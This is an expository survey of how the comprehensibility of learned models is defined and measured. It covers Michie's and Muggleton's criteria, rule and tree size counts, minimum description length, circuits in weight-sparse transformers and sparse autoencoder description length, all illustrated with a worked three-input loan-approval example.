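# Comprehensibility of Learned Models: Complexity Measures, Symbolic Outputs and Links from Outputs to Inputs

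## What does it mean for a learned model to be comprehensible?

A learned model is a procedure that a computer program derives from examples, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. A bank can give a learning program the files of past borrowers and the outcome of each loan, and the program will return a model that classifies new applicants as approved or refused. Such a model is comprehensible to the degree that people can follow it, apply it to new applicants themselves and tell which facts in a file led to a decision. This matters to the bank because a refused applicant may ask why, and a developer who finds a wrong decision needs to find its cause.

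Some researchers count something in the model, such as its rules, and use the count to estimate how hard the model is to understand. Others give the model parts made of words, logical statements or program code, which a person can read and trace backwards. Others leave the model as it is and work out which inputs produced a given output. All of this work needs some idea of what it means for a person to understand a model, and these ideas differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

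### Models, features, weights and networks

An input feature is one recorded fact about a case, such as whether an applicant has a steady income. In a simple kind of model, each feature has a weight, a number that the model multiplies by the feature's value. The model adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Engineers call a component that does this calculation a unit. To learn the weights, a program starts from arbitrary values, runs the model on examples, compares its answers with the known outcomes, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

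A neural network consists of many such units arranged in layers, with each layer's results becoming the next layer's inputs. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear step, such as setting every negative total to zero. Without this step, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum. Large networks have billions of weights.

Training adjusts the network's weights only to make its outputs agree with the known outcomes. No step assigns a meaning to the units in the middle of the network, and such a unit may respond to a mixture of features that no word describes. A network can therefore predict well without anyone being able to explain how. Engineers with access to the network can read every weight, but they lack a description that is short enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to use.

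Philosophers have disputed whether a model too complex to understand also lacks an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that it can still be explained. On one classical account, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law-like statement and particular facts: a steel bearing rolled across the table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody brought a magnet near. If a long list of laws that jointly entail the single law replaces it, the deduction is still valid and the event is as explainable as before. They hold that networks are explainable in the same way, and that added complexity damages only understanding. They therefore define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable. The distinction is little help to an applicant who receives a derivation with a million multiplications, but it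 correctly places the difficulty in the relation between a model and the people who have to read it.

### A loan model with three inputs

A loan approval model small enough to check by hand makes the definitions easier to compare. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: x1 for a steady income, x2 for a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower cannot) and x3 for a recent default. The model approves an applicant if (x1 or x2) and not x3, meaning the applicant has a steady income or a guarantor, and has not defaulted recently.

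A single unit can make the same decisions. Its weights are 1, 1 and −2, and it approves when x1 + x2 − 2·x3 is at least 0.5. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible:

| x1 steady income | x2 guarantor | x3 recent default | x1 + x2 − 2·x3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | refuse |
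| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |

The rule and the unit agree on every row, but the rule makes it plain that a default prevents approval whatever the other two inputs are. A person can read all the numbers in the unit and still misjudge it, even though it has only three weights. Someone who sees the weight −2 might conclude that a default counts twice as heavily as an income, but a weight of −5 would produce the same eight decisions, and so would any threshold above 0 and up to 1.

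### Michalski's postulate and Michie's criteria

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, described it as the creation or modification of stored information so that it becomes more accurate, larger in amount, or cheaper or faster to deliver. He added intelligibility to the user as a further aim. He also wrote of a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) summarises as the range of programs whose balance of storage and computation suits human understanding. At one edge of the window are programs that store too much. The table above has three yes-or-no inputs and eight rows, so anyone can use it. With thirty inputs it would have more than a billion rows, and nobody could hold it in mind, although looking up an answer would still take no calculation. At the other edge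 are short programs that need more steps than a person can carry out.

Ryszard Michalski's Comprehensibility Postulate of 1983, which *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable* reproduces, requires the results of induction (drawing general descriptions from examples) to be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce". Each component should be comprehensible as a single chunk of information that a reader can put directly into natural language. The loan rule meets this standard, since a loan officer might have written it, but the weighted sum that makes the same decisions does not.

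According to Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Michalski thought adherence to the postulate crucial, but later researchers rarely did more than equate comprehensible with simple. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy* (2013) reports an attempt to check the postulate with people, using drawings of trains that Michalski's clustering program had divided into two groups. The program described one group as trains with a short car and a closed top, and the other as trains that either have two cars or include a car with a jagged top. None of the 13 participants could sort the drawings into those groups. This counts against the claim that the program's descriptions resemble those a human observer would produce, because human observers should be able to find the groups that such descriptions pick out. It does not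 show that the descriptions were unusable, since sorting is a different task from applying a stated rule.

Michie's criteria of 1988 moved the test from the form of the description to its effect on a person. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out the three of them:

- The weak criterion requires a learning program to predict better as it receives more data.
- The strong criterion also requires it to provide its hypotheses in symbolic form.
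- The ultra-strong criterion also requires it to teach the hypothesis to a human, who must then perform better than a human who studied the training data alone.

At the bank, a program meets the weak criterion if its errors fall as it receives more loan files, and the strong criterion if it prints the rule. To test the ultra-strong criterion, the bank would have to give some trainees the rule and others the raw files. The program meets this criterion if the trainees given the rule judge new applicants better.

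The weak criterion is close to what most people in the field now mean by learning. In the usual definition, given by Riddle (1998), a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. This definition doesn't require a person to understand what the program has learned. Muggleton and his co-authors think that such definitions became standard in the 1990s because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, and that this choice favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

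The gap between the strong and ultra-strong criteria also matters, because symbolic output is not always comprehensible. Muggleton's group gives the example of explanation-based learning methods, which construct a formal proof that each training example is an instance of the concept. The proofs are symbolic and correct, but may still be far from anything a person would accept as an explanation.

### Comprehensibility as a test score

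Applying the ultra-strong criterion requires a measure of comprehension, and Muggleton and colleagues adapted theirs from school reading tests. In such a test, a child reads a short passage and answers questions about it, some of which require an inference, and the share of correct answers measures comprehension. Their version replaces the passage with a logic program, which is a set of rules about predicates (named properties and relations). In their example, the relation p holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some Z, and also between Z and Y. The relation p1 holds between X and Y if X is the father or mother of Y. Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the reader has to work out whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, and a reader who works this out will probably notice that p means "grandparent", although the program never uses that word.

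The formal definition follows the same pattern. The comprehensibility C(S,P) of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which a person from S, after brief study of P and without further sight of it, can use P to classify new material drawn at random from its domain. If n people each classify m cases, and person i gets k_i of them right, the estimate is

C = (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n) / (n × m).

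Suppose four trainees read the loan rule, hand it back, and then each judge all eight kinds of applicant, getting 8, 8, 7 and 5 right. The estimate is 28/32, or 0.875. This score needs careful interpretation because the rule refuses five of the eight kinds, so a trainee who understood nothing and refused everybody would still score 0.625.

Under this definition, comprehensibility depends on the population. C(S,P) can be high for loan officers and low for the general public, so no model has a single comprehensibility. The phrase "without further sight" means that people must remember the model, which penalises a long model even if each of its steps is easy. "Brief study" is vague, so the authors also defined the inspection time T(S,P), the mean time people spend studying the program before they apply it. They conjectured that long inspection goes with poor comprehension. If so, timing people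 could partly replace testing them.

Predicate names also affect comprehensibility. Muggleton and his co-authors call a predicate public if it belongs to the background knowledge of everyone in the population, and private otherwise. "Parent" is public for most adults, while p1 is private until the reader recognises it. They measure recognition as the proportion of times people give a private predicate its correct public name, and they also record how long people take to find it.

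With these quantities, the ultra-strong criterion compares two scores. C(S,E) is the accuracy of people who have briefly studied the examples E, and C(S,M(E)) is the accuracy of people who have instead studied the program that the learning system M derived from E. A system passes if the second score is higher, and Muggleton's group reports one that passed. In both conditions, people are tested on new cases from the domain of the hidden target concept, so a program that is easy to understand but wrong should not help its readers.

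*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) rejects the common claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition, and gives C(S,P) among its counterexamples. That is fair, but the formula is an average over people, so nobody can compute it from the model alone and every new model needs a new trial. This explains much of the appeal of counting a model's rules instead.

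### Simulatability and other abilities

Simulatability, which is closely related to C(S,P), is how well someone can predict a model's outputs from the model itself or from explanations of it. The definition does not require the person to have studied the whole model or to work from memory. A trainee who has seen only a few refusals, each with a note of the reason, could score well without having seen the rule.

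Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat prediction as one of six groups of abilities that people may mean by "understanding" a system. The others are recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, intervening to change it, explaining how it came about, and designing such a system from scratch. Their running example is software that ranks job applicants. A careers consultant with enough experience of the software can predict that a particular client will rank well without knowing how it works.

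Intervening is usually harder, because it requires reasoning backwards from a desired output to the changes that would produce it. In the loan model, an applicant with no income, no guarantor and no default can turn a refusal into an approval by finding a guarantor. This would not help an applicant with an income and a recent default, because the model refuses everyone with a recent default. A trainee who has only noticed that most refusals involve a default might predict quite well and still give the first applicant bad advice.

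Speith and colleagues arrange the six groups as a pyramid but do not claim that everyone moves through them in order. A person who lacks domain knowledge may be able to explain how a system reached an output but be unable to judge whether the output was appropriate. A high score on C(S,P) is therefore evidence of one ability, and the others need to be tested separately.

### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

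The definitions so far concern people who read the model, or at least learn to predict it. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, looked instead at what a system lets its user see. They had searched the proceedings of conferences on language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science from 2007 to 2016 for words such as "explain", and found that the fields attach them to different things. The search was a shallow one, by matching strings of letters, and it motivates their division more than it supports it. They distinguish these kinds of system:

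- In an opaque system the user cannot see how inputs become outputs, either because the owner keeps the mechanism secret or because inspecting it gives no insight.
- In an interpretable system the user can see, study and understand the mathematics that leads from input to output. Regression models and decision trees are examples. Deep neural networks are unlikely to qualify for most users.
- A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its output, usually words but sometimes images, with which the user can relate properties of the input to that output.

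A system can be interpretable without emitting symbols, and a comprehensible system may be entirely opaque inside. Doran et al. compare a comprehensible system to a doctor talking to a patient, who hears a diagnosis and the main signs that point to it but learns nothing about how the tests work. The same doctor resembles an interpretable system when explaining to colleagues the technical steps from test results to diagnosis.

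The loan model can take any of these forms. A website that returns only "approved" or "refused" is opaque. If the bank publishes the weights and the threshold, the system becomes interpretable to anyone who can do the sum. If the bank hides the weights but prints "recent default" beside a refusal, the system is comprehensible in Doran's sense, and most applicants would probably prefer it. But the definition doesn't require the printed words to have any connection with the calculation. A program that printed "recent default" beside every refusal would also emit symbols, but they would be false for an applicant who had no income or guarantor and had not defaulted.

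The word "comprehensible" thus has two meanings in this literature. Muggleton's group uses it for a score that people obtain with a model after reading it, and a decision tree can score very well. Doran and his co-authors class the decision tree as interpretable, and apply "comprehensible" to systems whose inner workings the user may never see. They treat comprehensibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how easily a given user can put together the symbols the system outputs, but they propose no test for it. The term is best reserved for the measured quantity, with symbols treated as one possible way to raise it.

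Doran and colleagues were dissatisfied with systems that only emit symbols, because the user still has to supply the reasoning. Two analysts with different background knowledge can explain the same decision differently from the same symbols. Doran and colleagues therefore proposed another kind of system, the "truly explainable" system, in which a reasoning engine combines the symbols with stored facts about the domain to deduce how the symbols bear on the output.

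### Models that are easy to apply and still implausible

A person can understand a model easily and still find it absurd. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore distinguish three aspects of interpretability, which they illustrate with weather forecasts. The syntactic aspect is whether the user can understand what the model encodes, as one understands a textbook definition. A model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones meets this criterion easily, but it fails on the epistemic aspect, which is whether the model agrees with what the user already knows. The pragmatic aspect is whether the model serves its purpose. A forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to understand and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

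They define each aspect by comparing models. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, which amounts to ranking models by C(S,P). It is more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. A model that approves every applicant would get a perfect score for comprehensibility but would be hard to justify to the bank's shareholders.

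Their best example is a pair of rules that a learning program found for predicting the quality of living in cities. One predicts high quality for any city that has hosted the Summer Olympics. The other predicts it for cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. Anyone can apply either rule in seconds, both fit the data well, and a link between a city's recording industry and its living standards is not unreasonable. But people rated the Olympic rule highly and the one about records poorly. The rules differ in how willing readers are to believe them, which a test of C(S,P) would not measure.

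The aspects are less clearly separated than their definitions suggest. The paper places plausibility under the epistemic aspect in one passage and under the pragmatic aspect in another. It also treats agreement with prior knowledge as a precondition of usefulness. This seems too strong, because a model that correctly contradicts what loan officers believe may be especially useful to the bank.

The separation holds well enough without that claim. If the guarantor condition in the loan rule were replaced with "has an even account number", the trainees would apply the rule just as accurately, but none of them should want to defend it to an applicant.

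## How is the size of a model counted?

A learning program may consider thousands of models before it returns one, which is too many to test with people. A computer can count a model's parts almost instantly, and researchers call such counts complexity measures. Only tests with people can show whether a model with fewer parts is easier to understand. The counts also need care, because each kind of model has different parts and models of different sizes can make the same decisions.

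### Rules, trees and weighted sums

A rule set consists of rules, each of which joins one or more conditions to an outcome. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, list the most common counts:

- the number of rules
- the number of conditions in the longest rule
- the number of different features that the rules mention
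- the overlap between the groups of cases that the rules cover
- the number of distinct values that each feature can take.

Written as a rule set, the loan model has 2 rules with 4 conditions in total. One rule approves applicants with a steady income and no recent default, and the other approves applicants with a guarantor and no recent default. The model refuses everyone else. The rules overlap on one of the eight kinds of applicant, those with a steady income, a guarantor and no recent default.

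Lowering one count can raise another. To remove the overlap, the bank would have to add "no steady income" to the guarantor rule, which brings the total to 5 conditions. An ordered list needs only 3: refuse if there is a recent default; otherwise approve if there is an income; otherwise approve if there is a guarantor; otherwise refuse. But a reader has to check the lines above the guarantor line before applying it. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Lakkaraju and co-authors preferred unordered sets for a related reason, which is that a reader can study each rule separately.

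None of these counts measures how a model is laid out on the page. When Yuan and colleagues arranged the same 18 rules in aligned columns instead of running text, the average time volunteers took to answer one type of question fell by about 19 seconds, from over 40 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy.

In a decision tree, the answer to each question leads either to another question or to a decision, called a leaf. The usual measures of size are the number of leaves and the depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path. A loan tree that starts with the question about default has 4 leaves. Defaulters are refused at once, the other applicants are asked about income, and only those without income are asked about a guarantor. A tree that starts with income needs the default question on both branches, so it has 5 leaves. Both trees have a depth of 3, so depth doesn't distinguish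 them. If all eight combinations of answers are equally common, applicants answer an average of 1.75 questions with the 4-leaf tree and 2.25 with the 5-leaf tree.

The mix of files can determine which of these trees the bank gets. The standard learning method is greedy, meaning it starts with the question that best separates approvals from refusals, then does the same on each branch. With equal numbers of every kind of applicant, it starts with the question about defaults and finds the 4-leaf tree. If only one file in twenty shows a default, a question about income or a guarantor separates the files better, and the method ends up with 5 leaves for the same decisions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison a newer method that searches for a provably optimal tree, and describes its trees as smaller than greedy ones.

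The size of a weighted sum is usually the number of its non-zero weights, since a weight of zero removes a feature from the model. The loan unit has three non-zero weights, and would still have three if the weight of −2 became −2.3718, although the longer number is harder to use without a calculator.

### Equations and logic programs

The size of an equation is usually the number of nodes in its expression tree, where every operation, variable and constant is a node. The expression x1 + x2 − 2·x3 has 7 nodes: three operations, three variables and the constant 2. If the notation also includes "max", which returns the larger of two numbers, a rule that gives the same decisions at the same threshold can be written as max(x1, x2) − x3, which has only 5 nodes. Programs that search for equations to fit data commonly use such a count to favour short ones.

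For logic programs, Muggleton and colleagues define the textual complexity Sz as the number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables. The loan model takes two clauses:

- approve(X) if income(X) and not default(X)
- approve(X) if guarantor(X) and not default(X)

Each clause contains three predicate symbols and three occurrences of X, and Sz does not count "not", so the total is 12. A programmer might prefer to invent a predicate for "income or guarantor":

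- approve(X) if backed(X) and not default(X)
- backed(X) if income(X)
- backed(X) if guarantor(X)

This version has an Sz of 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. The invented predicate makes the program longer because it is used only once. In the family relations that Muggleton and colleagues gave to students, an invented predicate for "parent" is often used more than once. Without it, the definition of great-grandparent needs eight clauses, one for each sequence of fathers and mothers, and has an Sz of 96. The invented predicate reduces this to 24. It also reduces the Sz of grandparent from 36 to 21, but raises that of grandfather from 18 to 21.

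Sz also doesn't measure what a reader has to do with the symbols. The definition of ancestor has an Sz of only 30, or 27 with the invented predicate, but it refers to itself because it defines a person's ancestors as the parents and the parents' ancestors. Muggleton and colleagues describe it as textually small and cognitively complex.

All the versions of the loan model make the same eight decisions:

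| Notation | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered rules | conditions | 4 |
| Unordered rules without overlap | conditions | 5 |
| Ordered list | conditions | 3 |
| Tree, default first | leaves | 4 |
| Tree, income first | leaves | 5 |
| Weighted sum | non-zero weights | 3 |
| x1 + x2 − 2·x3 | nodes | 7 |
| max(x1, x2) − x3 | nodes | 5 |
| Logic program, two clauses | Sz | 12 |
| Logic program, invented predicate | Sz | 14 |

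Size is therefore a property of the notation a model is written in, not of the function it computes. Comparing two rows that use the same count makes some sense, since a 5-leaf tree has more to read than a 4-leaf one, but comparing 3 weights with 4 leaves does not. Billa and colleagues reached the same conclusion for their benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods. They treated the sparsity of linear models and the size of trees as stand-ins for interpretability, but did not rank different classes of model by these measures because they saw no consistent and objective way to do it.

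### Penalties and limits in training

A learning program can use a count while it searches, by adding it to the error that it tries to reduce:

J(h) = E(h) + λ·S(h)

Here h is a candidate model, E(h) is the number of training cases it gets wrong, S(h) is its size, and λ is the number of errors that each unit of size counts as. The program returns the model with the lowest J.

Suppose the bank has one file of each kind and measures size in conditions. The exact rules make no errors and score 4λ. A cruder rule, which approves anyone without a recent default, is wrong only about the applicant with no income, no guarantor and no recent default, so it scores 1 + λ. Refusing everyone takes no conditions and makes 3 errors, so it scores 3. The program therefore picks the exact rules if λ is below 1/3, the cruder rule if λ is between 1/3 and 2, and refusing everyone if λ is above 2. The bank has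 to choose λ itself, because the files don't determine it.

Instead of penalizing size, the program can limit it. It then reduces E(h) alone, but considers only models with S(h) at or below some maximum K.

Both are hard to apply to neural networks. Training shifts the weights in small steps, which a count does not register, because a weight that shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 is still one non-zero weight. Finding the best selection of parts is in general NP-hard (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, *Structuring Sparsity*, 2026), which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Engineers therefore replace the count with something smoother, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, or pick parts greedily, or repeatedly set all but the largest values to zero. These approximations may miss the smallest adequate model. Even where good methods exist, small models can be slow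 to find. Across 216 datasets, Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly optimise for sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, puts size and errors into the same unit, so that nobody has to choose λ. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

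L(H) + L(D given H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to write down whatever the hypothesis gets wrong.

The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string on a fixed general-purpose computer. A short loop can print a million repetitions of "01", so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. No procedure can compute this length for every string. Minimum description length avoids this problem by fixing a code in advance and looking for the shortest description in that code.

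In the loan example, a hypothetical sender and receiver both have the applicants' files, but only the sender knows the decisions. The sender transmits rules for approval, then lists the files on which the rules are wrong. For each of the three inputs, a rule can require a 1, require a 0, or not mention the input. One choice among three takes log2(3) ≈ 1.585 bits, so a rule takes about 4.75 bits. This ignores the few bits needed to state the number of rules and exceptions.

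With one file of each kind, the cruder rule takes 4.75 bits. Its single exception takes another log2(8) = 3 bits, since the sender has to pick out one file among eight, which brings the total to 7.75 bits. The exact pair of rules takes 9.5 bits and needs no exceptions, so the cruder rule gives the shorter message.

With ten files of each kind, the cruder rule misclassifies 10 of the 80 files. There are about 1.6 trillion ways to choose 10 files from 80, so identifying the misclassified ones takes about 40.6 bits. The exact rules still take 9.5 bits, so they now give a much shorter description than the cruder rule and its list of errors.

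| Hypothesis | L(H) | Total bits, 8 files | Total bits, 80 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 5.8 | 72.9 |
| Approve if no recent default | 4.75 | 7.75 | 45.3 |
| The exact two rules | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

With eight files, refusing everyone and listing the three exceptions takes the fewest bits. The exact rules take more than the 8 bits needed to send the decisions one by one. Eight files are too few to justify any rule, and the method correctly selects none. Two files of each kind are enough to make the exact rules shorter, at 9.5 bits against 11.7 for the cruder rule.

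The answer still depends on the code. In this one, a rule with one condition adds as much to the total size as a rule with three, and a code for trees would produce different totals. The principle's origins also have little to do with human readers. Fürnkranz and colleagues explain that rule-learning programs favour small theories, based on Occam's razor or minimum description length, because this helps them avoid overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. That is a sound reason to expect better predictions from a small model, but it is not direct evidence that a loan officer will understand it.

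Some penalties are description lengths in another form. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets each of the three terms in its objective as a code length. The terms cover the remaining error, the numbers that describe each case, and every building block that the model uses at all.

### Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

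Nearly all the weights in a large language model are non-zero, so counting them across the whole model is useless to a reader. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models with a strict limit on the number of non-zero weights. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

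The researchers then counted the parts that each model needs for a single task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of nodes (individual neurons and channels) that could do the task to a fixed standard, and froze the other nodes at their average values. What remained is the circuit for that task, and its size is its number of edges, which are non-zero weights between two nodes. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted Python code equally well.

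The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes double marks from single ones, and a later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes. In a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, the main components have 283 edges in total, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

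They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. The nesting circuit averages over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would mislead the model. It misled both that model and dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that they had understood something real, and it is more persuasive than the edge count. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability.

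Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. On a task about question marks, though, only two of the sparse models beat the dense one. Drori then invented a nonsense task, where the model should write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". There was no reason for the original model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task. Pruning must have assembled one from parts that do other things, so a small circuit is weak evidence about how the model works.

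The count also depends on what the program does with the discarded nodes. Drori set them to zero, which usually gave much smaller circuits. He later suspected that freezing them at their averages would have been more faithful, though this would require about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. He advises against judging methods only by circuit size and task performance. He says his results discredit the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

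Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many of the remaining non-zero weights a person could understand individually. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. A weight passed if its description also held reliably on new text. In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still lack such a description.

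Training a sparse model from the beginning may be unnecessary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished dense model and replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The method fits AB to match W's outputs on sample data as closely as possible, with at most K non-zero entries in A and B combined. Each unit between the two matrices then connects a few inputs to a few outputs. On GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the resulting circuits needed fewer active edges than those of rival methods that matched the original equally well. Fitting took less than 1% of the data that the rivals used.

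Their work also shows how much a circuit's size depends on the unit counted. Standard algebra can split any weight matrix exactly into components, and a few of these may be enough for a task. But each component connects to almost every input and output, so a circuit with few components can still have many edges.

### Description length of sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, on the activations (the numbers the units produce) of the network they want to understand. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each dictionary entry stands for one recognisable concept. They usually measure the autoencoder's simplicity by L0, the average number of entries active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the need for such dictionaries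 because they find that a language model's own neurons are just as sparse.

Minimising L0 alone leads to an absurd result. A dictionary with a separate entry for every list of activations in the data has an L0 of 1 and explains nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead. To send one list of activations, the sender has to name each active entry and give its strength, so the cost is at most about

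L0 × (B + log2 D)

where D is the number of entries in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength. For a published autoencoder trained on GPT-2, L0 is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison flatters the autoencoder a little, because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations.

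For the absurd dictionary, Ayonrinde and colleagues count one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens and report 13,993 bits. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits; the larger figure appears to come from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them. The autoencoder's description is still shorter, but by about 30% rather than a factor of ten. The stronger objection to the absurd dictionary is the number of bits needed to transmit the dictionary itself, which the full principle counts as L(H) and the formula omits. For 25,000 entries, this number is modest when spread over a large dataset, but for one entry per possible text it would be astronomical.

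Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, all with the same reconstruction error, and calculated the description length of each. An intermediate setting gave the shortest description, and its dictionary entries looked like pen strokes. The entries looked like small fragments in less sparse autoencoders and like whole digits from the dataset in sparser ones. Strokes seem the most useful parts to a human eye, but the researchers made that judgement themselves, on a very simple dataset.

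They also show how L0 can reward needless entries. Suppose half of all applicants have an income and half, independently, have a guarantor. With one entry for each fact, L0 is 1 on average and the description takes 2 bits. With separate entries for "income only", "guarantor only" and "both", at most one entry is active at a time, so L0 falls to 0.75, but the description rises to about 2.4 bits. Minimising description length therefore favours the two original entries. A "both" entry would shorten the description only if incomes and guarantors occurred together often enough.

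Fel and colleagues applied the criterion to a different design in 2026. Some concepts, such as the direction of a curve, vary continuously and need several numbers, which an ordinary autoencoder scatters over several entries. Their "block-sparse featurizers" group the entries into blocks and count active blocks. This saves bits because the sender names the block once instead of naming each entry. Naming four separate entries out of 25,000 takes about 58 bits, while naming one block out of 6,250 takes about 13. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, all three versions of the featurizer gave shorter descriptions than autoencoders with single entries, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

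On artificial data with known components, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each component's variation, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. But Fel and colleagues built those data as sums of multi-dimensional components, the structure that blocks assume, so the result on DINOv3 is more informative.

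## Can complexity be measured without depending on how the model is written?

The loan rule, the loan tree and the weighted sum differ in size but make the same eight decisions. Measures that use only a model's inputs and outputs therefore give all three the same value, but they leave out some of what makes a model hard to follow. Other researchers measure how much work a computer needs to answer a question about a model or to prove something about its performance. This is closer to what an applicant or a developer wants from a model, but the result again depends on how the model is written.

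### Features, interactions and the shape of effects

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, split a model's output into a sum of simpler functions, a technique called functional decomposition. With three features, the sum is

f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f3(x3) + interactions

Here f0 is the average output, and each of the next three terms is a main effect, meaning the way the output changes with one feature on average. The interactions are whatever remains because the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. The decomposition yields these measures:

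- the number of features that ever change the output
- the interaction strength, which is the share of the output's variance that the main effects leave unexplained
- the main effect complexity, which is the number of parameters it takes to approximate a main effect with straight lines, averaged over the features with more weight on the influential ones.

If the loan model's approvals count as 1 and its refusals as 0, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 3/8 and the variance is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64. The model approves half of the applicants with an income and a quarter of those without, so income moves the average up or down by 1/8 and contributes (1/8)² = 1/64 to the variance. A guarantor contributes the same. The model approves three quarters of the applicants without a recent default and none of the others, so default contributes (3/8)² = 9/64. These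 main effects account for 11/64, about 73% of the variance, and the other 27% is interaction. The main effects fit worst for the applicant with no income, no guarantor and no recent default. Added to the average output, they give 0.5 for this applicant, but the model refuses the loan, so its output is 0.

Every version of the loan model in the previous section gets these values when the bank measures its decisions. The score x1 + x2 − 2·x3 is a sum of single-feature terms, so its interaction strength is 0, and all of the interaction in the decisions comes from the threshold. The bank therefore has to specify which output it is measuring. It also has to specify the mix of applicants. If only one in twenty has a recent default, default's share of the variance falls from 60% to 13% and interaction rises to 32%, although the model has not changed.

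With more features, a program has to estimate the main effects from a sample of cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) explains that functional ANOVA, the classical method, can give biased results when features depend on each other, because it extrapolates to unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Molnar and colleagues use accumulated local effects instead. Their program moves a feature slightly in cases that already have a nearby value, averages the changes in the prediction, and adds up these averages along the feature's range.

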